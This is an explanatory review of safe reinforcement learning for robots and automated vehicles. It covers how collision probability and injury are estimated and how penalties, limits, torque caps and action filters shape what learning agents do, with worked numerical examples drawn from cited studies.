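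As the agent improves, its recent experience contains fewer failures, and a network trained on that experience can lose its ability to recognise danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) deals with this by storing unsafe experiences separately and continuing to train on them. Failures are then more common in training than in reality, so the estimated probabilities are too high unless the training corrects for this, as CollisionPro's does. Old failures may also come from a clumsier policy and be of little use for estimating the current policy's risk.

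Testing also has to take the policy into account. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) checked a learned hazard critic on the actions the finished agent took, and found that it classified a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. Whether an action counted as unsafe depended partly on what the agent did afterwards. The same critic could therefore have a different error rate with another policy, and a calibration correction fitted to old runs can become inaccurate when the policy changes.

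Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to control the problem by limiting how much the policy can change in one update. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + B - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\delta$ is the limit on the policy change. The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in failure probability, across all states, when the new policy chooses the actions. The term $B$ accounts for the error from relying on data from the old policy, and it shrinks as the updates get smaller.

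The only value of $\epsilon_C$ that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee in advance is 2. With the settings from the experiments ($\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$), this makes $B$ about 2,800, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The critic would have to overestimate by 28 on average to cancel $B$, but its outputs cannot exceed 1. Even without a guarantee in advance, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below 0.0007 for $B$ to drop below 1. The theorem explains why small policy changes help, but the evidence that the method reduces failures comes from the simulations.

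## How is the damage of a collision estimated?

An agent can learn about its collision probability from safe passes, but it can learn how much damage a collision does only by colliding, which could injure pedestrians. Researchers therefore usually calculate the damage from a formula, which a designer either invents or fits to accident records.

### From fixed penalties to lost energy

The simplest damage model assigns a fixed number to each kind of hazard. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a simulated car whose reward falls by 10 if it hits another vehicle and by 15 if it hits a pedestrian or a cyclist. Driving off the road also lowers the reward by 15, and arriving raises it by 25.

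These numbers imply trade-offs that a designer may not have intended. A 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian carries an expected penalty of 1.5, and a 16% chance of hitting another vehicle carries one of 1.6, so the agent should prefer to endanger the pedestrian. Counting only these final rewards, a trip that ends either in arrival or in hitting a pedestrian, with probability $p$, has an expected reward of $25 - 40p$. This is better than staying parked for a reward of 0 as long as $p$ is below 62.5%. Li and Okhrin also use a separate term based on an injury formula. But a fixed penalty on its own ignores speed, so a nudge in a car park counts as much as a crash on a motorway.

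Damage estimates can account for speed through momentum or kinetic energy. The Lambda-Field uses the momentum that a robot would lose on impact, and Kahn's planner uses the square of the speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy. The choice between them can change the agent's decision. Suppose one route has a 20% chance of hitting a wall at 2 metres per second, and another has a 5% chance of hitting it at 6 metres per second. Multiplying each probability by the speed, as a momentum-based estimate does, gives scores of 0.4 and 0.3, so the agent would prefer the second route. Multiplying by the square of the speed gives 0.8 and 1.8, so it would prefer the first.

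Both measures fail badly when the robot could hit a person. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, and the two move on together. Total momentum stays the same, so their shared speed is 1,500 × 10 / 1,575, or 9.5 metres per second. The car loses about 710 kg m/s of momentum, and about 3,600 joules go into damage to the car and the pedestrian. If the car instead hit a concrete wall and stopped, it would lose 15,000 kg m/s and 75,000 joules, both 21 times as much. A planner that minimised lost momentum or energy would therefore choose to hit the pedestrian rather than the wall.

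### From change of speed to injury

The car slows by only 0.5 metres per second in this collision, while the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore calculate the change separately for each party. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,u, \qquad u = \sqrt{v_A^2+v_B^2-2\,v_A v_B\cos\alpha}$$

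where $m$ stands for mass, $v$ for speed and $\alpha$ for the angle between their directions of travel. The quantity $u$ is the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction in front of it gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. For the same car hitting three different standing objects, the formula gives:

| Object | Change for the car (m/s) | Change for the object (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
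| Pedestrian, 75 kg | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Car, 1,500 kg | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Lorry, 15,000 kg | 9.1 | 0.9 |

Geisslinger and colleagues then turn the change of speed into a harm $H$ between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The coefficients $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the position and steepness of the curve, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The team used crash records from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, to fit one curve for vehicle occupants and another for pedestrians and cyclists. $H$ is the probability that a crash causes at least a serious injury, which means level 3 or higher on a six-level medical scale. Multiplying $H$ by the collision probability gives the overall probability of such an injury, which is easier to interpret than an arbitrary penalty.

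$H$ excludes property damage and does not account for a person's age or sex. The team chose not to rank death above a lifelong injury. As a result, the model cannot distinguish a broken thigh from a death, and it assigns almost the same harm to any two crashes that are both nearly certain to cause serious injury.

The paper doesn't give the fitted coefficients, but invented values illustrate how the curve behaves. With $c_0 - c_{\text{area}} = 5$ and $c_1 = 0.4$ per metre per second for both people, the harm is 0.23 for the pedestrian and 0.008 for someone in the car. If $c_1$ were 0.5, the pedestrian's harm would be 0.44, so a modest error in the steepness can nearly double the estimate.

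The curve also never reaches zero, so it predicts some harm even when a collision causes no change of speed. With the invented coefficients, this harm is 0.007, which accounts for most of the 0.008 for the person in the car, because a heavy vehicle's speed hardly changes when it hits a pedestrian. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, acknowledges that the curve never reaches zero but considers this unimportant, on the grounds that a collision with no change of speed would require both parties to be standing still. The error matters more for slow robots. If a delivery robot used this curve, each gentle nudge at 0.5 metres per second would count as a 0.8% chance of serious injury.

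Accident records have their own biases. In the NHTSA data, crashes on the driver's side appeared more harmful than the same crashes on the other side because someone is more often sitting there. Geisslinger and his colleagues corrected this by treating the two sides as equal. Unreported minor collisions are also missing from such records, so the estimated harm at low speeds is probably too high.

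Li and Okhrin take both formulas from Geisslinger and colleagues, who cite no earlier source for them. The logistic fit may well be their own, but the change-of-speed formula follows from conservation of momentum and is certainly much older. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, use a closely related formula and credit it to other work on collision risk. Their version has the automated car's own mass in the numerator, so it measures how much the speed of whatever the car hits changes. The pedestrian in the table then scores 9.5 and the lorry only 0.9, although the lorry is by far the more dangerous for the car's passengers. Mustafa and colleagues say that their measure ignores how vulnerable each road user is.

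Another option is to simulate the crash. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) develops models that predict how far a car would crumple against a rigid barrier and how fast it would hit a pedestrian. A steering system then takes the path with the lowest injury severity. Simulation could help with new kinds of robot that have no accident records. But crumpling and impact speed are different quantities, so the choice between the barrier and the pedestrian depends on how the designer converts each into injury severity.

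### Why average probability times average damage can be wrong

Fast encounters often have both a higher collision probability and higher damage. Suppose a robot can't tell whether an approaching forklift is moving at 1 or 5 metres per second, and both speeds are equally likely. The collision probability is 0.1 at the lower speed and 0.5 at the higher one. The damage grows with the square of the speed, so it is 1 or 25. The expected harm is

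$$\tfrac12(0.1\times 1)+\tfrac12(0.5\times 25)=6.3$$

The average probability is 0.3 and the average damage is 13, and their product is only 3.9. For a probability $p$ and damage $D$ that both vary, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[pD]=\mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[D]+\operatorname{Cov}(p,D)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when probability and damage tend to be high together. Here it is 2.4, which is the amount by which the product underestimates the expected harm. Using the damage at the average speed makes the error larger, because the damage at 3 metres per second is only 9, which lowers the product to 2.7.

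Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the expected harm. If a robot slows down wherever collisions are likely, the collision probabilities might be 0.5 for the slow encounters and 0.1 for the fast ones. The true expected harm is then 1.5, but the product of the averages is still 3.9.

The damage estimate should be the average damage per collision, as the definition of expected harm requires, not the average over all encounters. In 1,000 encounters with the forklift, 50 of the slow ones and 250 of the fast ones end in a collision. The average damage per collision is therefore 21, and the correct expected harm is 0.3 × 21 = 6.3. An agent that records the damage after each collision gets this average automatically, but one that predicts damage from typical speeds does not.

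Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, avoid the single product by adding up the damage over all the ways in which two vehicles could collide. In simplified notation, their risk is

$$R=\int_{\mathcal A} p(x)\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]\,dx$$

Here $x$ is a configuration of the two vehicles (the distance, direction and relative heading of one as seen from the other), $\mathcal A$ is the set of configurations in which they overlap, and $s$ is the damage. The method represents each vehicle by a row of circles and, for every distance and direction, finds the headings at which the two vehicles' circles overlap. It averages the damage over the other vehicle's possible speeds and, if several pairs of circles overlap, over those pairs. It then weights each result by the probability of the configuration. If $s$ is 1 everywhere, the integral is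 the collision probability.

The integral allows the damage to depend on which parts of the vehicles meet, so a crash into a driver's door can be assigned more damage than one into a rear bumper. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that the other vehicle's position, heading and speed are independent. The forklift's speed affects both whether it reaches the robot in time and how hard it hits. Treating position and speed as independent means multiplying 0.3 by 13, which gives 3.9 again.

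### Whose damage counts

If a car's damage estimate counts only harm to its own passengers, it gives little weight to avoiding pedestrians. With the invented coefficients in the example, the estimated harm is 0.008 for someone in the car and 0.23 for the pedestrian, so leaving out the pedestrian removes about 97% of the estimated damage.

Adding up the harm to everyone ignores how the harm is distributed. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore add two terms to the average risk of all road users, where a road user's risk is the collision probability times $H$. One is the average difference in risk between any two road users, and the other is the largest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability. This last term would be too large without the usually small probability, so the method raises the harm to a power of 1 or more.

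Geisslinger's dissertation uses three invented examples to show that each term on its own can lead to a strange decision. In each example, the planner picks whichever of two options, A or B, has the lower score.

| Option | Average risk | Difference in risk | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: 50% chance of harm 1 for one person, none for the other | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1B: 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
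| 2A: certain harm of 1 for both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2B: 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one person, none for the other | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3A: certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for the other | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3B: 50% chance of harm 1 for each | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Considering only the average risk favours 1A, which puts all the risk on one person. Considering only equality favours 2A, which injures both people for certain. Considering only the largest harm favours 3A, even though its average risk is higher. Geisslinger suggests that many people would find option B more intuitive in all three cases, and uses this to argue for combining the terms.

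But combining the terms makes the decision depend on their weights. If all three terms have equal weight and the power is 1, the planner chooses 1B and 2B but still chooses 3A. It would choose 3B only if the largest harm had less than about 0.38 times the weight of the other terms.

A fourth term reduces the weight of a road user who is responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues keep this reduction below 100%, because at 100% the car would ignore that person's safety.

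They tested the first three terms, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users never reacted to the car. They compared this "ethical" planner with a selfish one that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the car's risk was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but the risks for others were clearly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. However, the total harm that accidents caused to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, which the team attributes partly to the small number of accidents.

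Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this approach assesses risk using only the information available to the automated car. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have exact information about its own path that the other driver lacks. They also criticise the approach for ignoring differences in severity between the two parties. This second criticism seems mistaken, because the change-of-speed formula already assigns different harms to the pedestrian and the car.

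Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair of vehicles. The first is based on the car's uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the second on an estimate of the other driver's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic version minimises only the first risk, an altruistic version only the second, and a collective version the average of both. They tested the three versions in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest on merging lanes and a highway. They set the other driver's uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because no good model exists for what other drivers expect.

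The collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic version, and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the highest total risk, because it put the car at much more risk without consistently lowering others' risk much more than the collective version did. Taking other drivers into account did not always slow the car down. On a merging lane, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

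These percentages compare scores from the planner's own risk model, not injuries, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. The damage model was based on kinetic energy and behaved so differently from the two viewpoints that the team did not fully switch the speeds when changing viewpoint. The tests therefore mainly show the effect of different uncertainty, and provide little evidence about collisions such as the one between the car and the pedestrian, where the main difference is in the damage.

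Protecting others does not necessarily increase a car's own risk. Li and Okhrin tested cars on 75 recorded traffic scenes that they had not used in training. Under the strictest of three cost limits, a car trained with the combined ethical cost had an average risk of 0.029 for itself and 0.071 for others. The averages were 0.041 and 0.099 for a car trained only to protect itself. Under the loosest limit, however, the car trained only to protect itself had the lower risk for itself, 0.025 against 0.031. The results varied widely between scenes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

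### Setting the scale

Multiplying every damage by the same number does not change which route has the lowest expected harm, although any limit on expected harm has to change with it. What matters for the choice is the ratio between damages. If two routes have collision probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ and damages $D_A$ and $D_B$, the agent should prefer route A when

$$\frac{D_A}{D_B}<\frac{p_B}{p_A}$$

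In the earlier choice between a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 16% chance of hitting a vehicle, the decision reverses once the pedestrian penalty exceeds 1.6 times the vehicle penalty. Li and Okhrin's ratio is 1.5, so raising the pedestrian penalty from 15 to 17 would reverse it. If the chance of hitting a vehicle were 50%, the ratio would have to exceed 5 to reverse the decision. A rough damage scale is therefore good enough when one route is much more likely to lead to a collision, but not when the expected harms are close.

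Safety margins are less sensitive to the scale, as the earlier example with normally distributed position errors showed.

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights of their terms, which they accept may differ between countries. They also leave open the maximum acceptable risk. The car may exceed this limit only if every available path does, and the planner then considers only risk, ignoring comfort and travel time. The dissertation later sets the weights using a survey, which can measure how people weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's but not whether the injury curve is accurate.

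The scale could also be based on how dangerous an obstacle looks to people. *A human behavioral pedestrian simulation model with reinforcement learning approach* (Trinh, 2021) gives obstacles different danger levels and trains simulated pedestrians to plan their paths around them. The goal is to make the pedestrians walk like real people, not to minimise injuries. Human observers judged how natural the paths looked. A danger level that produces a natural path may still be a poor estimate of damage, because people misjudge danger. Trinh notes, for example, that children often fail to recognise it.

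## How does the estimate change what a learning agent tries?

An estimate of expected harm makes an agent safer only if it affects the agent's actions. Designers use it in four main ways: they subtract it from the reward as a penalty, set a limit on it, restrict the robot's force or speed while it is high, or have a filter replace a dangerous action with a more cautious fallback action.

### One choice under a penalty and under a limit

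Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard by three routes. If expected harm is treated as a penalty, the robot scores each route by its progress minus a weight $w$ times its expected harm, then chooses the route with the highest score.

| Route | Progress | Expected harm | Score if $w=1$ | Score if $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the loading bay | 10 | 6 | 4 | −8 |
| Along the edge of the bay | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
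| Round by the corridor | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The robot takes the bay when the weight on the harm penalty is below 0.5, the edge when it is between 0.5 and about 1.58, and the corridor when it is higher. With a harm limit of 1 instead of a penalty, the robot may take only the corridor.

The right weight depends on how the designer measures progress. If someone doubled every progress score to make the robot hurry, the robot would no longer choose the corridor at a weight of 3, because the edge would score 10 and the corridor 9.7. A harm limit of 1 would still allow only the corridor. But a limit of 0.05 would rule out every route, so the designer would need a further rule, such as stopping or taking the least harmful route.

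Most learning methods limit the average harm over many episodes, which is less strict. With an average limit of 1, the robot could drive along the edge on 47% of its trips and take the corridor on the rest. Its average progress would rise from 5 to about 6.4, but each trip along the edge would still have an expected harm of 2, twice the limit.

Algorithms usually enforce such a limit by adjusting a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training, as RADPO does. In the yard, the weight would hover around 1.58, where the edge and the corridor score the same, and the robot would alternate between them.

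### How large a penalty has to be

If every step costs the agent some reward, a crash can be attractive because it ends the episode and stops further costs. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate a penalty large enough to prevent this in tasks where each episode ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state. The reward for entering an unsafe state has to be lower than

$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

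$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step. $D$ is the longest average time that an episode can take under any policy that eventually ends it. $C$ measures how much control the agent has. It is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. (Only changes that make some difference can sensibly count, since under the printed definition two equally safe routes would make $C$ zero.)

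If rewards range from −1 to 0 and $D$ is 20 steps, the bound is −20 for $C=1$ and −200 for $C=0.1$. The penalty must be larger when the agent has little control because caution then prevents fewer crashes. If 20 extra steps lower the chance of a crash by only 10 percentage points, avoiding the crash must be worth 200 to justify the extra steps.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any larger penalty, the best policy has the lowest possible chance of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. With a smaller penalty, this is no longer guaranteed, but the best policy can still be safe. For example, a robot whose shortest route already avoids the ditch needs no penalty. Their claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe for all rewards is therefore too strong.

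An agent in unfamiliar surroundings doesn't know $D$ or $C$, so the practical version sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest future rewards that the agent has estimated so far. In a small grid world with lava, penalties that were too small led agents into the lava, and very large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well, and it was larger when the agent slipped more often.

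The team also tested the method on a harder version of Safety Gym's goal task, in which touching a forbidden circle ended the episode. Averaged over ten runs, it had far fewer collisions during training than an ordinary learning algorithm and two methods with a cost limit of 0. The finished policies also failed much less often, although they earned less reward. In the original task, the episode continues after contact, a case the theorem does not cover. There the method still had the lowest costs but struggled to earn reward.

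This penalty doesn't depend on damage, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking a vase as for hitting a child. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty by severity. But a smaller penalty for breaking a vase could fall below the bound, and the guarantee would then no longer cover vase-breaking.

### Penalties and limits in traffic

Expected harm can also enter the reward before any collision happens. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, train a simulated car whose reward at each step includes

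$$-5\sum_i P_i H_i, \qquad P_i=\left(1-\frac{\text{TTC}_i}{1.5}\right)^2$$

The sum covers the road users near the car, and TTC is the time to collision in seconds. $P_i$ is 0.25 when TTC is 0.75 seconds and 0 when TTC is above 1.5 seconds. Neither $P_i$ nor the risk score of Mei and colleagues is a measured probability.

$H_i$ is the change in the automated car's own speed in a collision, so it underestimates harm to cyclists and pedestrians.

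The method also uses $P_iH_i$ as a cost with a limit, separately for each road user, and adds further limits on actual collisions. These limits can conflict. When a cyclist cuts in ahead and another car follows one metre behind, braking reduces the danger in front but increases it behind. During training, the corrections for the two dangers can partly cancel out, so the car learns little from the situation. Lian and colleagues therefore multiply the correction for each limit $k$ by a priority between 0 and 1:

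$$w_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_k}}, \qquad x_k=\ln\lambda_k+\rho_k+3\Delta_k$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$ grows while the car exceeds the limit. The term $\Delta_k$ mainly measures how much more of that cost the chosen action is likely to cause than the car's usual behaviour would. The fixed setting $\rho_k$ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for a car alongside and −2 for the car behind. If $\lambda_k$ is 1 and $\Delta_k$ is 0 for all three, their priorities are 0.5, 0.18 and 0.12.

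The tests took place at one simulated junction, where a cyclist ran a red light while other cars limited the automated car's room behind and to the side. In 100 trips, the policy trained with BAP-SRL collided 9% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best of the other methods, 23% for an ordinary Lagrange-multiplier method and 44% for PPO without limits. With only 100 trips, the true rate for BAP-SRL could be from about 4% to 16%.

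Collisions with the cyclist fell from 16% under the ordinary Lagrangian method to 2%, but collisions with the car alongside rose from 1% to 4%. When the team set $\rho_k$ to −2 for everyone, the total collision rate doubled to 18%, and collisions with the cyclist rose to 9%. The results therefore depended heavily on the fixed priorities, which may partly compensate for a damage formula that undervalues the cyclist.

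PPO probably trained on the same reward, and if so, its result suggests that the penalty alone was too weak. The agent received a reward of 100 for arriving and a penalty of 100 for a collision. Counting only these two amounts, making a trip has a higher expected reward than standing still as long as the chance of a collision is below 50%.

The limits did not hold either. A collision counted as 50 and the limit for each road user was 0.1, which allows one collision in 500 trips. The finished policy collided 10 to 20 times as often. During training, its collision rate was similar to that of the other methods and became the lowest only in the late stages. Training took place in a simulator, so these collisions were harmless and the car had the exact positions of everyone around it.

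Li and Okhrin compared a penalty with a limit more directly, using the same combination of collision probability and injury for both. Their full method combines the limit with a network that has a memory of recent observations. It also trains repeatedly on the moments that the network predicted worst, because high risks are rare in the data. The table shows the average risk to other road users at the strictest limit.

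| Version | Risk to others |
|---|---|
| No harm term | 0.398 |
| Penalty | 0.158 |
| Limit, without the extra repetition | 0.165 |
| Limit, without memory | 0.213 |
| Limit, with both | 0.071 |

A limit missing either addition was no better than a penalty. At the two looser limits, the incomplete versions had risks between 0.134 and 0.166, again close to the penalty's. During training at the loosest limit, only the full method brought its average cost below the limit. These numbers are calculated risks, not collision counts.

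### Limiting force while the robot learns

In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), Held, McCarthy and colleagues aimed to keep expected damage below a bound at every update, not only after training. They trained a simulated robot arm to swirl a full cup without spilling, then continued the training in a different simulation or on a real robot. At first the arm could use only a little torque, the turning force at its joints, and the limit rose as the arm made fewer mistakes.

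Their rule is

$$p_u\,T_{\lim}\le D_{\text{safe}}$$

where $p_u$ is the share of time steps in which the robot tilts the cup too far, $T_{\lim}$ is the torque limit, and $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the acceptable expected damage. The rule assumes that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit. If damage instead grew with the square of the torque, doubling the limit would require a quarter of the error rate rather than half. Held and colleagues note that the method also works with other damage functions.

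The next round of movements may be worse than the last, because both the policy and the torque limit change. After each round, the software therefore adds two allowances to the measured error rate and sets

$$T_{\lim}=\frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p_u+\Delta_1+\Delta_2}$$

$\Delta_1$ is the chance that the policy outputs a torque above the old limit, since raising the limit would let such actions through. $\Delta_2$ is the largest share of the policy's action probabilities that one update is likely to change. The method assumes that all these new actions could be unsafe.

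With the experiment's settings, $\Delta_2$ is about 0.13. If $D_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5, the measured error rate is 0.2 and $\Delta_1$ is 0.05, then the new limit is about 1.3 newton metres. Even after a round without errors, the limit could not exceed about 4 newton metres.

The software also never raised the limit by more than 5% at a time. In simulation, raising it from the starting value of 0.1 newton metres to the maximum of 3 therefore took at least 70 updates, or about an hour of robot movement.

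The simulated robot kept its average expected damage below the bound throughout learning. A version with a fixed limit of 3 newton metres far exceeded the bound in the early rounds. Removing either allowance also caused violations. In some trials with other bounds, the full method exceeded the bound because five episodes were too few to measure the error rate accurately. Larger batches solved this problem.

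The real arm had so much friction that the team started with a torque limit of 1.8 newton metres and set $D_{\text{safe}}$ to 1.3. At the start, the rule therefore held only if the arm tilted the cup too far in less than 72% of cases, whereas in simulation the initial limit was safe even for a robot that always failed. All three test runs still stayed below the bound. In another test, with a cup full of almonds, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in 8.3 minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits, over five repeats each. These counts are better evidence than the calculated damage because they measure actual spills.

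A force or speed limit lowers the damage even when the robot cannot yet predict its mistakes. Kahn's robots similarly drove slowly wherever their predictions were uncertain. But such limits do little to prevent some kinds of damage. A slow robot can still fall down a stairwell, and a weak arm may drop a heavy load that a stronger one would hold.

### Replacing dangerous actions

A filter checks each action before the agent carries it out. With the conservative safety critic, the agent redraws actions until it finds one with a low enough estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a separate backup policy solely to avoid collisions. When the estimated risk of the proposed action is above a threshold, the robot carries out the backup policy's action.

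The most accurate check simulates the proposed action followed by $N$ steps of evasive movement, and accepts the action only if nothing collides. If the next proposed action fails the check, the robot starts to follow the escape path already simulated for the last accepted action. The robot never collides as long as the simulation matches reality and the software finds a new collision-free path at least every $N+1$ steps.

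Kiemel and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that made ten decisions per second. The arm faced moving obstacles in three settings: an asteroid and a space station circling it on fixed paths, balls flying at it from random directions, and a person reaching for random points without trying to avoid it. Without a filter, an arm that moved at random collided after about 3 seconds on average.

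Looking further ahead helped much more when the obstacles were predictable. With the asteroid, the average time to a collision was 6.8 seconds when the software simulated one step of evasion, 170 seconds with five steps, and more than 2,000 seconds with 20. With the person, it was 11 seconds with one step, 63 seconds with five, and only 72 seconds with 20. The simulated person's next target was random and often differed from the real one.

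The choice of fallback also mattered. An earlier method by two of the same researchers just brakes the arm. Its average times to a collision were only 14 to 32 seconds, because a stopped arm can't dodge a ball.

At five steps, the simulation already took longer to compute than the movement itself, tooslow for real-time use on the test computer. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict whether the backup policy would avoid a collision. One network takes the current state and the proposed action as input, while another takes only a state. When the second network is given the current state, it tends to respond too late, when the robot is already in danger. It works better with the next state, but then the software has to forecast where the obstacles will be. With an accurate forecast, this version had the longest time to a collision for any given share of replaced actions.

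The threshold sets how often the filter replaces an action, from never at 1 to always at 0. The table shows the results after agents had trained to reach for targets with the filter on. For each setting, the higher replacement rate comes from a lower threshold.

| Setting | Actions replaced at the start of training | Targets per second, state and action | Time to collision, state and action | Targets per second, forecast state | Time to collision, forecast state |
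|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | 14% | 1.01 | 423 s | 0.94 | 887 s |
| Asteroid | 16.5% | 0.93 | 428 s | 0.90 | 1,647 s |
| Balls | 15% | 0.70 | 69 s | 0.71 | 69 s |
| Balls | 30% | 0.52 | 89 s | 0.51 | 83 s |
| Person | 6.5% | 0.79 | 96 s | 0.70 | 114 s |
| Person | 7.5% | 0.49 | 191 s | 0.63 | 139 s |

Stricter thresholds made the agents safer but slower. The forecast helped most with the asteroid, whose path was predictable. The forecast in these experiments was ideal, so the version that used it would probably do worse with real sensors.

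A second task, in which the arm shot balls into moving hoops, has separate collision figures for early training and for the finished policy. With the filter in place, the untrained agent collided on average every 832 seconds with the asteroid, every 1,258 seconds with the person and every 78 seconds with the flying balls. After training, the average time between collisions rose to over 20,000 seconds for the asteroid and the person, but only to 86 seconds for the balls. The filter thus prevented most collisions from the start, while training added little protection against the balls.

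An agent that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it. In the reaching task, the agent was rewarded only for progress towards the target. With the person present, the filter replaced 6.5–7.5% of the agent's actions at the start of training and 10–17% after training. The finished policy would therefore be unsafe without the filter.

The fallback can also be worse than necessary. If the delivery robot proposes the loading bay and the filter stops it, the robot makes no progress, even though the corridor was safe. Kiemel and colleagues suggest that future filters could search for a safe action close to the one the policy proposed. Their networks also predict only the chance of a collision, so bumping the table counts as much as hitting the person. Multiplying the predicted chance by the damage before comparing it with the threshold would fix this.

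### Why an agent can stay too cautious

When the estimate is too low, the agent keeps taking the dangerous action, and the resulting collisions correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high can last indefinitely, because the filter blocks the action and the agent never gets the safe experiences that would lower the estimate.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a shield, a filter that lists the allowed actions in each state. The agent knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. It counts the outcomes of its actions, and the software regularly recalculates the shield from these counts.

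Some versions of the method estimate a range for each probability instead of a single number. Suppose the chance of reaching an unsafe state after an action is between 10% and 30%, and the designer accepts up to 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it.

The downside of each choice depends on how quickly the range narrows. Hoeffding's inequality, which one of the versions uses, gives a 95% range of about $\pm\sqrt{1.84/n}$ around a single estimated probability after $n$ tries. Suppose an action's true risk is 5%. A robust shield with a 20% limit allows the action only once the range has shrunk to ±15 percentage points, which takes about 82 tries. But the agent can't make those tries while the shield blocks the action.

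An optimistic shield lets the agent collect the data it needs, but it also allows collisions. If an action's true risk is 30%, the lower end of the estimated range rises above 20% only after about 185 tries, about 55 of which end in an unsafe state. This might be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner that bumps into chairs, but not for a robot next to a stairwell. Guaranteeing that all the ranges in a large model are correct at once requires wider ranges and even more tries.

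The shield allows an action if some way of continuing keeps the risk over the next $h$ steps at or below the limit. If no action qualifies, it allows those estimated to be nearly as safe as the safest one. This rule gives little protection at the start if every action could lead to a hazard, because without data the worst-case estimates are all about equally bad and the shield allows nearly every action.

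After a few safe tries, one action may look safest, and the shield may then block the others even if one of them is better. Mitta and colleagues' agents got stuck in a similar way on the slippery bridge.

The shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken. An agent that takes 100 independent 1% risks has a 63% chance of at least one accident, even if the shield correctly allowed each one.

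An agent can escape the trap by starting with better information, such as a prior that roughly describes how the robot moves. It can also escape if its mistakes do less damage. Held's robot could keep practising with a poor policy because its low torque limited the damage, and these attempts provided the error rate that the software needed to raise the torque limit. A filter that blocked the same movements at any force would have prevented the robot from collecting that data.

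## When is information worth the risk of collecting it?

A robot that maps mines or weak floors learns the most by visiting the areas it knows least about, but if it is destroyed there, it can make no more observations. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a robot should choose its route. In the paper's model, the robot learns about a patch of ground only by crossing it, so it cannot collect information without some risk.

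### Information and risk along a path

The model divides the ground into cells. Each cell $c$ has a belief $b(c)$, the probability that it contains a hazard given everything observed so far. It also has a lethality $\ell(c)$, the chance that such a hazard destroys a robot that enters. The product of the two is the chance of losing the robot in that cell. There are two ways to add these products up over a path:

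$$R_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{c} b(c)\,\ell(c), \qquad R_{\text{fail}} = 1-\prod_{c}\bigl(1-b(c)\,\ell(c)\bigr)$$

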